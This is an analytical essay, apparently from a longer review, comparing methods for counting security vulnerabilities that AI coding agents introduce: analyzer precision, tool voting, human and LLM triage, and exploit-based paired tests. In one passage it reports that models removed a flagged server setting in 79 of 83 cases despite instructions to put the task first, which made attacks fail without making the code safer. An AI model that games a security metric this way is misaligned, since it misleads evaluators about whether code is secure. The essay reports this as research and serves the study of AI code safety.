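With the corrected patterns, 2.9% of agent requests contained at least one match, compared with 4.6% of human ones, the reverse of Baumann and colleagues' result. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Kraishan counted requests to popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025, while Baumann and colleagues counted findings per line among early adopters of a logging tool in 2026.

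The result of such comparisons depends a good deal on whether matches are counted per request or per line. In Kraishan's data, 9.5% of Claude Code's requests had a match, about twice the human share, but its median request changed 495 lines, while the medians for the other groups were between 52 and 96. Bigger requests have more places for a pattern to match. Per line, the difference between each agent and the human developers was negligible.

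### How the studies checked their findings

Of the four groups, only Liu and colleagues report a measured precision for their findings. They manually checked 99 randomly chosen issues and found that 85 (85.9%) were real. Allowing for sampling error, the true precision is between about 78% and 91%, which would be very respectable for an automated count.

The overall precision of 85.9% is almost no evidence of how accurate the security findings are. The 99 issues came from findings of every kind, and Liu and colleagues don't mention balancing the sample by type. Only 4.7% of all their findings concern security, so a random sample of 99 would contain about five. If all five were false alarms and 85 of the other 94 issues were real, the overall precision would still be 85.9%. Even if all five were correct, the evidence would be weak, since an analyzer with a true precision of 55% would get five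 out of five right one time in 20.

Precision may also be lower for security findings than for other findings. A reviewer can usually tell from one file whether a variable is unused, but may have to read much of the project to decide whether an attacker can influence a shell command.

They also report a recall of 100%, but this follows from how they drew the sample. It contained only issues the analyzer had flagged, so it couldn't include a missed problem, and recall would have been 100% for any analyzer that was right at least once. For the same reason, the reported accuracy equals the precision.

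Liu and colleagues partly answer these objections in their discussion of limits. They write that static analysis can flag technically correct code that matches a risky pattern, and that their security findings count active vulnerabilities together with unsafe patterns that are currently dormant. They therefore don't claim to have found 22,687 vulnerabilities, and criticism that assumes they do misreads the paper.

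They conclude, however, that developers should be especially cautious about security because agents introduce more security issues than they fix. This conclusion assumes that false alarms are about equally common among introduced and fixed findings. People and agents are probably more likely to fix real flaws than false alarms, so the fixed findings may be more reliable. If 90% of the fixed findings were real but only 60% of the introduced ones, the ratio of introduced to fixed issues would fall from 1.5 to 1. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured either. The changed-line filter described in the previous section biases the ratio the other way, making agents look better than they are. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

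Reviewing 100 security findings from the 22,687 would narrow this down considerably. At ten minutes each, the review would take about two working days, and a second sample from the fixed findings would take another two.

Rabbi and colleagues describe no manual review of the 853 Semgrep findings, though they checked other parts of their study by hand. They labelled a sample of requests as security-related or not, judged 339 commit messages, and sorted all 219 rejected requests by the reason for rejection. In their limitations, they treat the findings as indicators of potential issues and note that a single tool with default rules may miss some vulnerabilities.

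By Rabbi and colleagues' figures for each agent, 51 of the 354 merged requests (14.4%) had new findings, compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13.2%). One of their main conclusions is that reviewers are missing security weaknesses. But maintainers would also merge flagged requests at this rate if they had checked the flagged code and correctly found nothing wrong with it, and the counts alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

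Hasan and colleagues rely on an earlier study that reported a true positive rate of 80.49% for Semgrep. Even if that figure is right for the code in that study, it may not hold for silent Python pull requests, where insecure code may be rarer.

Their results also strengthen the suspicion from the previous section that lost matches, not coincidence, explain why agents so often introduce and fix the same weakness at equal rates. The agent Devin has only one accepted request, which is counted as both introducing and fixing eval injection. Some of the other matching percentages also seem to come from single requests. Among rejected requests from Cursor, 6.67% introduced unsafe deserialization (CWE-502, rebuilding program objects from untrusted data) and 6.67% fixed it, which is what one request in 15 would give.

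When a single request removes a weakness and adds the same kind, the simplest explanation is that the agent moved or slightly changed the code. This is an inference, since the agent could instead have replaced one dangerous call with another. The 98.53% is a net figure, so lost matches don't affect it.

### The argument from security debt

The remaining argument for automated counts is that risky patterns deserve to be counted even if no attacker can use them today. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now and make later work harder, and Liu and colleagues extend the idea to security. For example, a shell call with a variable in it is safe only while every caller passes harmless text, so everyone who later works on the code has to know this and keep it true.

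The `download` function from the earlier examples lends the argument some support. A pattern rule finds nothing new when somebody later adds the web handler, so researchers who use such rules have to count the problem when the agent writes the shell call or miss it. Waiting until the code is exploitable would also shift the blame to whoever added the handler, who may never have opened the file containing the shell call.

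Some of the cases that Liu and colleagues describe need no such defence. In Microsoft's data-formulator project, Copilot added a web endpoint that inserts a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, so an attacker who controls that name can change what the query does. A maintainer removed the code several weeks later. At the other end of the range, a commit by Devin in December 2024 requested a web page without setting a timeout, so the program could wait forever if the server never replied. That call was still in the project when Liu and colleagues checked. An automated count gives these two equal weight, although few people would consider them equally serious.

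The debt argument justifies counting findings that aren't exploitable yet, but not findings where the code is fine. In the first version of the study, the most common security finding was "subprocess without shell check" (4,334 cases). The name matches Bandit's rule for calls that *don't* use a shell. Together with Bandit's rules for program names without a full path and for importing the `subprocess` module, it made up 35% of the 24,607 security findings. These rules flag the safe version of `download`, so the study would have recorded new debt for an agent that followed the security advice. The switch to Semgrep in the current version should have removed many of these cases.

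Liu and colleagues also point to how long the findings last. In the first version of their paper, 41.1% of the security findings were still in the latest version of the project, compared with 22.7% of the code smells. They suggest that fixing security problems takes a deeper understanding of the program. But developers have no reason to remove a false alarm, so a large share of false alarms among the security findings would produce the same pattern. The cumulative total of surviving issues, which passed 100,000 in February 2026, is even harder to interpret because it covers issues of every kind and grows whenever agents write more code.

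Security debt matters in proportion to the chance that a dormant pattern later becomes reachable by an attacker, and none of these studies measures that chance. Liu and colleagues follow each finding from the commit that introduced it to the latest version of the project, so their data might make an estimate possible. Someone could take the surviving shell calls that were harmless when the agent wrote them and check how many now have a caller that passes in outside input.

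## The view that findings need agreement between tools and human review

Some researchers would not count a risky shell call against an agent until a second tool had flagged the code and a person had read it, mainly because they think most findings are wrong. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) cites an estimate that between 8% and 30% of analyzers' security findings are real, depending on the programming language. It also cites a report in which Ghost Security, a company that promotes its own testing method, judged 91% of 2,166 findings to be noise. The figure was 99.5% for command injection in projects built on Flask, a Python web framework. These numbers don't come from studies of agents' code, but if the rates are similar there, a raw count of findings mostly shows how often agents write code that looks like a weakness.

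People who hold this view count a finding only if more than one analyzer reports it and a person confirms it. Analyzers that work differently should rarely make the same mistake, so agreement between them is some evidence that a problem is real. A reviewer can then check what the analyzers' rules don't cover, such as whether the project has its own escaping function. People who hold this view accept that both steps will also discard some real problems. Sajadi and colleagues, who have applied this approach most fully to agents, describe their totals as conservative estimates.

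### The SWE-bench study from its first version to its latest

The first version of their study, from July 2025, compared developers' fixes with patches from Meta's model Llama 3.3, used alone, and from the agent frameworks OpenHands, AutoCodeRover and HoneyComb. A framework is the software around a model that lets it search a project, run commands and try again. The latest version, from November 2026, adds the framework SWE-agent and a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano.

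Llama's patches cover all 21,294 issues in SWE-bench, while those from the frameworks and GPT-5.4 nano cover only the 2,294 in its test set, partly because of cost. AutoCodeRover costs about $0.70 per issue, so running it on the other 19,000 would have cost over $13,000. The agents date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents introduce vulnerabilities.

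Sajadi and colleagues scanned the touched files before and after each patch with Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit, and kept the new findings. A file passed if at least two of the three tools had flagged it. One author then read the candidates and decided which were vulnerabilities, using the triage rules described in the first section.

| Source of the patches | Issues | New findings from the three tools | After the vote | After human review |
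|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 1,440 | 185 | 135 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 1,398 | 17 | 12 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 1,894 | 195 | 44 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 1,057 | 54 | 4 |

The 1,894 findings for OpenHands are the sum from the three tools (447 from Semgrep, 64 from CodeQL and 1,383 from Bandit). The prose of the first version gives only Bandit's 1,383 as the total.

In the first version, the vote column counts files with at least one vulnerability, and the 17 files from developers contain 20 vulnerabilities. The raw total counts every finding, so a file with ten findings adds ten to it but only one to the vote column. The fall from 1,440 to 185 therefore makes the vote look stricter than it was.

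The rows also cover different numbers of issues. On the 2,294 test issues alone, the reviewer confirmed 44 vulnerabilities from OpenHands, nine from Llama, four from SWE-agent, three from GPT-5.4 nano and two from developers. The last four counts are too small to rank against each other. About half of the test issues have known defects, such as unclear descriptions or faulty tests, but those issues account for only ten of OpenHands's 44 vulnerabilities.

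Some of the code that passed the vote is clearly dangerous. For one issue in the quantum computing project Qiskit, Llama passed user-supplied strings to Python's `eval()`, which runs text as code. The developers' version strictly cleaned the same strings. Another issue was a request to strengthen the hashing that scrambles stored passwords. The project already supported Argon2, which is deliberately slow to hinder password guessing. Llama wrote a new hasher based on SHA-256, which lacks that protection, and checked passwords with the even weaker MD5.

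The first version used the vote without human review, so comparing it with the latest version gives some idea of what the review changed. The main ratio stayed similar, with Llama introducing about nine times as many vulnerabilities as developers in the first version and about 11 times as many in the latest.

Some of the more detailed conclusions changed between the first version and the latest. The first version listed weak cryptography, with 12 cases, among the weaknesses typical of Llama and absent from developers' patches. The latest version lists only three cases. The first version also reported no eval injection in developers' patches, but the latest lists one case. In the first version, Llama's vulnerable patches contained more new Python code than its patches in general (107 lines on average, compared with 82). In the latest version, they contain less. Sajadi and colleagues may have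 changed other parts of the calculation, so the human review may not explain all of these differences.

### Scratch files in an agent's diff

OpenHands's published total fell from 148 to 44 between the two versions of the paper, although the patches were the same. The vote had left 195 candidates. Sajadi and colleagues removed 12 in test files and 35 in scripts that the agent had written to reproduce the bug, such as `reproduce_error.py`, arguing that these files don't normally go into production or run regularly. That left the 148 reported in the first version. For the latest version, they also removed 75 in tool artifacts, which are by-products of the agent's work rather than part of the repair. The reviewer confirmed 44 of the remaining 73.

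The total fell by 104. Counting only findings in files that were part of the repair removed 75 of those, and this simple rule needs no security expertise. The reviewer's judgment about the code accounts for only the other 29.

Agents produce many such files because they work by running commands inside the project's folder, where they write small test scripts, save output and sometimes install packages. If a benchmark treats everything in the folder as the patch, the diff includes all of these files. Installed or copied packages (vendored code) are especially troublesome because each old flaw in someone else's library then looks like one the agent introduced. A developer would normally leave these files out of the commit.

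In the first version, Sajadi and colleagues blamed OpenHands's high total on loops in which the agent rewrote large parts of the project, and they concluded that more autonomy can increase the risk. But about half of the 148 vulnerabilities behind that conclusion were in tool artifacts. In the latest version, they state that the study does not isolate autonomy as a cause.

Whether to exclude scratch files depends on the research question. They are irrelevant to whether the repair itself is safe. But in a study of public commits, a committed reproduction script is part of the project, and a filter that removes only tests, documentation and configuration would presumably keep it.

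Counting affected issues instead of vulnerabilities would have made the result change much less between versions. In the first version, the 148 vulnerabilities came from 15 issues, and three of those issues accounted for 124. In the latest, the 44 vulnerabilities come from 11 issues, and three of those account for 35. The number of vulnerabilities fell by 70%, but the number of affected issues fell by only about a quarter. In the latest version, OpenHands introduced a confirmed vulnerability in about 0.5% of the test issues.

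### What agreement between tools is worth

Sajadi and colleagues voted on files rather than lines because analyzers can report the same problem in different ways. Their example involves `marshal`, a Python module that rebuilds objects from stored bytes and isn't safe on untrusted data. If the vote had required matching reports, two tools that found the same unsafe use might not have counted as agreeing.

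Matching findings by file can pair unrelated ones. For example, Bandit has a rule that reports every `assert` statement. If it flags an `assert` on line 10 and CodeQL flags a regular expression on line 400, the file still meets the agreement requirement. The reviewer can reject both findings, so this mainly adds review work.

But the vote also favours large changes, which give the tools more chances to flag the same file. Sajadi and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that reviewing the selected files can't remove it. The bias affects their most consistent result about risky patches, that vulnerable ones change more files. In the first version, Llama's vulnerable patches changed 1.72 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its patches. The vote alone could produce some of that difference.

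A more serious problem is that the vote can drop a dangerous finding, as it does with the constructed diff from the second section. Bandit and Semgrep both flag the harmless new shell call with `DATA_DIR`, so `web.py` passes the vote. Only CodeQL can follow the visitor's text from the new web page to the old call in `download`. It reports the result in `fetch.py`, where the other two tools find nothing new, so the dangerous finding fails the vote. The reviewer would probably reject the harmless finding, and the commit would then have no vulnerability recorded against it.

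This happens because two of the three tools work in much the same way, and Semgrep's `shell=True` rule comes from Bandit. To see how much this could matter, suppose three analyzers like the hypothetical one from the first section, with 80% recall and 90% specificity, vote on files of which 5% are insecure.

| Method | Recall | Secure files wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyzer | 80% | 10% | 30% |
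| Two of three, with independent errors | 90% | 2.8% | 63% |
| Two of three, if two analyzers are identical | 80% | 10% | 30% |

When the analyzers' errors are independent, voting doubles precision and raises recall. If two of the analyzers always agree, they decide every vote, so the result is the same as using one of them alone. Bandit and Semgrep fall between these two cases, since Semgrep has many rules that don't come from Bandit.

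Analyzers can also make the same mistake without sharing any rules. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran CodeQL, Semgrep and two other tools on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs from a software security non-profit. About half of the programs are vulnerable, and the rest are safe but built to look vulnerable. At least one tool flagged over 92% of the safe programs, and several tools shared many of these false alarms.

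One of the safe programs stores a visitor's text and a fixed string in the same table under different keys, then retrieves the fixed string and uses it in a command. CodeQL and Semgrep both report command injection, because neither tracks which key holds which value. A two-of-three vote would accept this false alarm.

Sajadi and colleagues manually checked 60 warnings that only one tool had raised, 20 from each tool, to see what the vote discards. Six pointed to insecure code that the patch had added. Four of those six were in developers' patches, so the insecure code that the vote misses may not be spread evenly between people and AI systems.

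They warn against treating this as an estimate of how much the vote misses. The sample is small, and it gives CodeQL the same weight as Bandit, which reports far more. Still, six out of 60 is compatible with a true share of about 5% to 20%. The tools produced 2,838 new findings for Llama and developers together. If the vote discarded 2,000 of them and only 5% were real, it would have missed 100 real problems, compared with the 147 that the reviewer confirmed.

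### The judgment of one reviewer

Two people independently labelled the GitHub issues in the study and agreed very closely (Cohen's kappa was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Only one person decided which findings were vulnerabilities, so the study has no agreement figure for the step that reduced Llama's 185 candidates to 135. Having a second person review a sample would have shown how much the final counts depend on the reviewer.

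Assuming that an attacker controls every function's arguments saves the reviewer from tracing each function's callers. The assumption also suits library code, including web frameworks like Django. It is harder to defend for Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pylint, which checks code style. Developers mostly run these tools on their own files, and someone who can choose the arguments can usually run commands on that machine anyway. In the first version, two of the three issues with the most OpenHands vulnerabilities came from these two projects. These findings aren't necessarily wrong, because an online service could run either tool on strangers' files, but they depend on a scenario that the reviewer didn't have to establish.

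The triage rules can also make a reviewer drop a real vulnerability, because it can be hard to tell whether an input check is adequate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in an Android sound driver that an earlier AI filter and an earlier manual review had both dismissed. The code looks safe because the driver rejects any count above 16 just before copying values into a list with 16 places.

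The check rejects counts above 16, but the count arrives as a signed 64-bit number, so it can be negative. The value −(2³² − 17) therefore passes. The driver then stores it as a 32-bit number, which cuts off the upper half and leaves 17, and the loop writes past the end of the list. The manufacturer had already released a fix for this bug. Python doesn't cut off integers this way, so this particular mistake can't occur in Python code, but code in any language can contain a check that looks complete and isn't.

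### Letting a language model do the triage

At ten minutes each, the 22,687 security findings of Liu and colleagues would take one person nearly two working years to review. A language model could read them all in a few days at most, and several groups have tested whether models judge such findings correctly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that AI reviewers generally remove most false alarms but may also suppress real vulnerabilities.

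Feiglin and Dar's benchmark, SASTBench, gives an AI agent a project and the suspicious lines of code, and the agent has to decide whether the problem is real. Of the 2,737 entries, 299 contain a vulnerability from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities in particular products. The other 2,438 are Semgrep findings from the same projects, which Feiglin and Dar treat as false alarms.

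The best agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt written by a security researcher, recognised 58% of the real vulnerabilities. Only 17% of the entries it called real were real, not much better than the 11% it would have got by calling everything real. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.148. It removed about 1,580 of the 2,438 presumed false alarms, but also about 125 of the 299 real vulnerabilities.

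In one example, which resembles the Android bug, a web project used text patterns to keep a redirect on its own site. The patterns allowed addresses starting with two slashes, which browsers treat as another site. With a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 assumed from the name `pathname` that the variable could hold only a file path, and labeled the code safe. With the more detailed prompt, it examined the patterns and found the flaw.

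A vote among several AI reviewers would probably not help much, because the models tended to be right or wrong on the same entries. Analyzers' errors are also correlated.

These low scores may not be typical. The models are from 2025, and the labels are uncertain because nobody checked that each Semgrep finding was false, although Feiglin and Dar filtered out those closest to known vulnerabilities. The real vulnerabilities come from the CVE list, whether or not Semgrep would have flagged them, so many may be subtler than those a reviewer sees in an analyzer's output.

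Feiglin and Dar also tested whether a program could tell the two groups apart without examining the project. They trained simple classifiers on a numerical summary of each entry, and the best scored 0.26 on held-out projects. They regard this as limited success, but the score is higher than any agent's, though on a smaller test set. The two groups therefore evidently differ in ways that have little to do with whether the code is safe.

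Results on the OWASP programs are much better. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) used the model Qwen 3.5 Plus to review Semgrep's findings. This cut false alarms from 560 to 64 and removed only 40 of 1,273 correct findings. By the paper's figures for each weakness, about 33 of those 40 were trust boundary violations, where a program mixes trusted and untrusted data in one place. Recall for that weakness fell from 82% to 42%, so a researcher who used this filter would conclude that the weakness had become much rarer.

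Xiong and Zhang tested three agent frameworks on the same programs. Their best combination reduced the share of safe programs still flagged from over 92% to 6.3%. The programs are short and artificial, with most of the evidence a reviewer needs in one file. They have also been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. To address this, Xiong and Zhang also used a smaller set of C and C++ findings from after the model's training cutoff. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 identified 95.5% of the false alarms in that set, compared with 36.4% for a single prompt without an agent. Most of the gain came from the agent's ability to search other files and work in several steps.

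Li and colleagues tested a newer model on harder material, 200 analyzer warnings from Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. They used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, which could search the whole source code. It filtered out 124 of the 160 false alarms, but also 18 of the 40 real bugs. When they told it to prioritize keeping real bugs and to keep any doubtful warning, it still filtered out 11 real bugs, and almost as many false alarms as before. A better model and a more careful prompt therefore don't solve the problem on their own.

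Their alternative, EVIDENT, doesn't let the model decide whether to dismiss a warning. Dismissing one requires showing that no possible input triggers the error, and a plausible explanation can't do that. Instead, the model writes a small C program that sets up the conditions in which the suspicious code runs. Automatic checks confirm that the program hasn't restricted the inputs or skipped part of the path that the warning describes. An analyzer called Frama-C/Eva then examines the program for every value the inputs could take, and EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva rules out the error.

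With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 false alarms and no real bugs. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Eva's results and let it make the final decision, it dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it was wrong about how C handles integers.

| Reviewer | Material | False alarms removed | Real problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Feiglin and Dar) | CVE entries and Semgrep findings | 65% | 42% |
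| Qwen 3.5 Plus (Ameen and colleagues) | artificial Java programs | 89% | 3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | Android driver warnings | 78% | 45% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, told to be careful (Li and colleagues) | Android driver warnings | 77% | 28% |
| EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | Android driver warnings | 64% | 0% |

The finding of no lost bugs is uncertain because the sample had only 40 bugs. A method that loses 7% of bugs would still have about a one-in-20 chance of losing none of them. Li and colleagues also developed their automatic checks on the same 200 warnings, although with programs written by a different model. EVIDENT handles memory and integer errors in C, while agent studies mostly deal with Python and JavaScript, so using it there would require a different analyzer and different checks.

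Researchers who only need a total can tolerate some wrong verdicts, because dismissed bugs and accepted false alarms partly offset each other. Suppose Codex reviewed 1,000 findings with the error rates from the Android test, keeping 55% of the real problems and 22.5% of the false alarms. If 300 were real, it would keep about 320, which is nearly the right total, although almost half of the findings it kept would be false. If only 50 were real, it would keep about 240, nearly five times the true number. Researchers can't tell from the total alone how close it is to the true number.

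If the error rates are known, the total can be corrected. Let *k* be the share of findings that the model keeps, *r* the share of real problems it keeps and *f* the share of false alarms it keeps. Then the share of findings that are real is

*b* = (*k* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the first case, *k* is about 0.32, and the formula correctly gives roughly 0.3. The rates would have to come from the study's own findings because they vary widely with the material, as the table shows. To estimate them, a person could review random samples of the findings the model kept and those it dismissed. That might take a few weeks instead of two years. It would work best with a model that clearly separates real problems from false alarms, because when *r* and *f* are close, small errors in either produce large errors in the result.

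## The view that only a working exploit or a failed security test should count

Some researchers count a flaw only if an attack on the running program succeeds or a security test fails. They want to see what the program does, whereas a vote between tools or a reviewer's verdict is an opinion about its code. A successful attack is the most direct evidence for a study that means to count vulnerabilities in the strict sense. To attribute the flaw to an agent, the study must also show that the same attack fails on the baseline.

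Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) make this case for web servers in *BaxBench*. Unlike a static analysis finding, a successful attack guarantees that the server is insecure. Testers can also try the same attack on any server, whatever its language or framework, while an analyzer has to support each one.

### Running one attack on two versions

An exploit is an input or series of actions that makes a program do something it should refuse to do. A security test runs such an attack automatically and passes if the program withstands it. The paired test has five steps.

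1. State who the attacker is, what they control and what result would count as success.
2. Build the baseline and the changed version in the same environment, with the same dependencies and settings.
3. Check that the feature under attack works with ordinary input.
4. Run the same exploit against both versions, from a fresh start each time.
5. Run it against a version known to be safe, where it should fail.

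| Exploit on the baseline | Exploit after the change | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| fails | succeeds | the change introduced the vulnerability |
| succeeds | succeeds | the vulnerability was already there |
| succeeds | fails | the change fixed it, or broke the feature |
| fails | fails | no evidence either way |

Lunghi and colleagues ran into the problem that the third step guards against. Their tasks required web servers to listen on all network addresses so that the tests could reach them from outside, but Semgrep flags this setting. When models received the finding, they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. The typical replacement made the server unreachable, so attacks failed, which lowered the attack rate without making the code safer.

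The fifth step catches faulty exploits. For example, a script that counts any server error as a successful attack would probably report success against the safe version too.

The paired test needs no rule for matching findings, because moving or renaming code doesn't change how the program responds. In the constructed diff from the second section, a visitor can run commands through the new import page and read files outside the reports folder, and neither attack works on the baseline. The paired test would count two vulnerabilities, whereas the three matching rules gave five, four and one. It would leave out the harmless new shell call with `DATA_DIR`, which anyone who accepts the argument from security debt will see as a gap.

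The attack fails on the baseline simply because the import page doesn't exist there. The attribution is still right, since nobody could attack the program this way before the agent's commit. But the comparison can't show whether the agent built the page badly or whether any such page would be dangerous. A safe implementation of the same feature, such as the developers' own version, is a better control. If there isn't one, a researcher can repair the agent's version and confirm that the attack fails and the page still works.

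Agents may also copy flaws that a project already has. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that new code can be much less secure when the existing code is insecure. Suppose an agent adds a second page with the same injection flaw as the first. An attack on the old page works before and after the change, but an attack on the new page works only after it. The first step therefore has to specify which page to attack, or the result will depend on which one the tester chose.

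### The Django patch

One of OpenHands's patches for SWE-bench shows why it can be important to state what the attacker controls. Django lets a programmer declare that certain values must be unique in a database table, and the declaration can include a sort order. When someone submits a form, Django checks the rule with a database query. A bug put the sorting keyword `DESC` into the query's `WHERE` clause, where it isn't valid SQL, so the check failed with an error.

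The developers fixed this by removing the sort order before building the query. OpenHands bypassed Django's query builder and assembled the SQL text itself, using this line to add a condition for each field:

```python
conditions.append(f"{qn(field_name)} = %s")
```

The `%s` is a placeholder for a value, which the patch passes to the database separately from the SQL text so that the database doesn't treat it as a command. But the field name becomes part of the SQL text. Bandit and Semgrep both flagged the code, and Sajadi and colleagues present it as a new SQL injection vulnerability (CWE-89). They ran no exploit. Their reviewer read the code and assumed, as with every finding inside a function, that an attacker could control the input.

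To exploit this code, an attacker would have to control a field name. On an ordinary Django site, field names come from the programmer's source code, and anyone who can edit that can already run whatever they like. A visitor who fills in a form supplies only values. The flaw could matter in an application that builds its tables from user input, such as a service where customers design their own forms and name the columns. Even there, `qn` might block the attack. This is Django's customary short name for a function that puts quotation marks around a name, and whether it protects the query depends on how it handles a quotation mark inside the name.

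Two tests would settle most of this. The first would submit form values containing SQL syntax to an ordinary site with a uniqueness rule. OpenHands's version should pass, because it sends the values separately from the query. The second would give a column name containing SQL syntax to a small application that takes column names from its users, then check whether the database receives one odd name or an altered query.

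The developers' fix is a better control here than the baseline, where a rule with a sort order produces an error before any attack could work. If the column-name attack works on OpenHands's version but not on the developers' version, OpenHands's patch introduced a vulnerability for applications of that kind. If it works on both, those applications would have been unsafe with either patch.

In a patch that OpenHands wrote for the testing tool pytest, a child process saves its result to a file, and the parent process reads the file back with the unsafe `marshal` module. An attacker would have to change the file after the child writes it and before the parent reads it, so anyone writing an exploit test would first have to find out who else can write to the file.

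### How researchers build the tests

Vero and colleagues wrote descriptions of 28 small web applications, such as a calculator that evaluates expressions sent by its users. A model has to build each application in 14 frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. Each description specifies the server's endpoints and request format, so the same attacks can be run against every implementation of it.

Some attacks use only the server's public addresses, for example to request a file outside the permitted folder. The others inspect what the server leaves behind. After a run, the tester can open the database and try a list of common passwords against the stored ones. The task instructions specify where the model should put the database so that the tester can find it.

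Security experts chose the benchmark's attacks by starting with those they suspected would work. They then looked for more in sample solutions by people and by GPT-4o, partly by hand and partly with Snyk Code, a commercial analyzer. The analyzer therefore influenced which weaknesses the benchmark covers, but it isn't used to judge whether an attack succeeds.

Other benchmarks start from vulnerabilities that developers have fixed. Researchers take the project as it was before the fix, remove some of the code and ask an agent to write it again from a description that doesn't mention security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) has 186 tasks based on such fixes, covering 79 types of weakness.

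Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found that many ready-made security tests for known CVEs were unfit for grading. The tests often searched the source text instead of running the program, so a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comments. Five security experts, helped by an AI agent, rewrote the tests for every CVE they selected. A rewritten set had to meet these conditions:

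| Version of the code | Functional tests | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | pass | fails |
| Repaired | pass | passes |

As a further check, Wu and colleagues pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments. If this version passed a security test, that test was checking the source text rather than the program's behavior.

They also grade function and security together, because a solution that does nothing withstands every attack. Across six agents, 73.6% to 91.3% of solutions passed the functional tests, but only 16.4% to 25.1% also passed the security tests. Every task covers code that once contained a vulnerability, and the selection of public CVEs favored large repairs in large projects, so these figures don't estimate how often everyday changes are vulnerable.

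Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closest to the paired test in *SecureVibeBench*. They wanted to put agents in the position of the person who made the mistake, so they had to find the commit that introduced each vulnerability. They couldn't just use the version before the repair, because the flaw may have been in the code for years by then.

The researchers studied memory errors in C and C++ programs. Each error comes with a proof of vulnerability, a program that triggers the error if it is present. They used the project's history to find commits that might have introduced the error, then ran the proof on each candidate, its parent and the later repair. The proof had to succeed only on the candidate. The agent starts from the parent, so the researchers know that this attack failed on the baseline.

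The proof covers only the original vulnerability, and an agent might introduce a different one. Chen and colleagues therefore also scan the agent's patch with Semgrep, and keep the two kinds of evidence apart:

- If the patch behaves differently from the original developer's on the project's tests, it is "incorrect".
- If it behaves correctly but the proof succeeds, it is "vulnerable".
- If the proof fails but Semgrep reports a new risk, it is "suspicious".
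- If neither happens, it is "secure".

This seems a sensible way to use an analyzer when no exploit is available, because it never counts a finding as a confirmed vulnerability. Each false alarm still moves a patch out of the "secure" group, so the best agent's 23.8% of correct and secure patches depends partly on Semgrep. Wu and colleagues list a benchmark named SecureAgentBench with the same 105 tasks and average of 42.5 lines per change, so it is probably the same benchmark under another name.

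### From published vulnerabilities back to agents

Researchers can also start with vulnerabilities that have already been reported and check whether an agent wrote the faulty code. Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab does this with a public tracker, Vibe Security Radar. The process described on its method page amounts to five steps.

1. Collect security advisories, the public notices that describe a vulnerability and the affected software.
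2. Find the commit that repaired each vulnerability.
3. Use `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to trace the repaired code to the commit that introduced the flaw.
4. Look in that commit for traces of 40 AI coding tools, such as co-author trailers and bot email addresses.
5. Have a language model study the repair, then judge whether the AI-labelled commit really caused the vulnerability.

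In its latest counts, covering 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 AI-linked cases, 43 of them rated critical or high, among 46,831 advisories. Only 24% of the advisories, about 11,200, came with a fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Cases are counted by month of disclosure, so the rise may reflect more searching for bugs as well as more AI-written code.

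Some of the cases would be hard to find with pattern rules. For example, a plugin for the agent software OpenClaw checked senders against an approved list, but it accepted a match on display name as well as ID. Senders can change their display names, so an attacker could get in by using an approved ID as a display name. Such code contains no obviously dangerous call, and a before-and-after scan might well report nothing.

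Dividing 78 by the number of advisories doesn't give the share of vulnerabilities that AI tools cause. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, calls the count a lower bound, not a ratio. His example is OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but most traces of the tools are gone, and the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. Those 20 still made up more than a quarter of the 74 confirmed at the time, so one project has a large effect on the total. The count is also unreliable for comparing tools. Georgia Tech's April 2026 news release *Bad Vibes* notes that Claude Code and Copilot account for most cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

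The tracing can also pick the wrong commit, according to the method page. In the constructed diff, fixing the report page would restore the two lines that the agent deleted, but newly added lines have no earlier author to trace. Tracing the neighbouring lines would lead to whoever wrote the `send_file` call instead of the agent.

Chen and colleagues found candidate commits for 1,632 vulnerabilities by a similar search of the project's history, but could confirm only 254 by running the proofs. The other candidates may still be correct, since a proof can fail for practical reasons, such as an old version that no longer builds. The tracker uses a language model's judgment instead of running proofs. Its method page lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model that the lab warns may misjudge borderline cases, while the recent entries list GPT-5.4.

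Even a correct trace has the same limits as any commit label, so *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for agents in the commits that repair published vulnerabilities, treats its cases only as candidates.

### What a failed attack leaves open

The main objection to this standard is that exploits test only the attacks somebody thought of. In BaxBench, the attacks on each application cover 3.3 types of weakness on average, so a server that withstands them may still have another flaw. Vero and colleagues therefore describe the share of programs that survived the attacks as an upper bound on the share that are secure.

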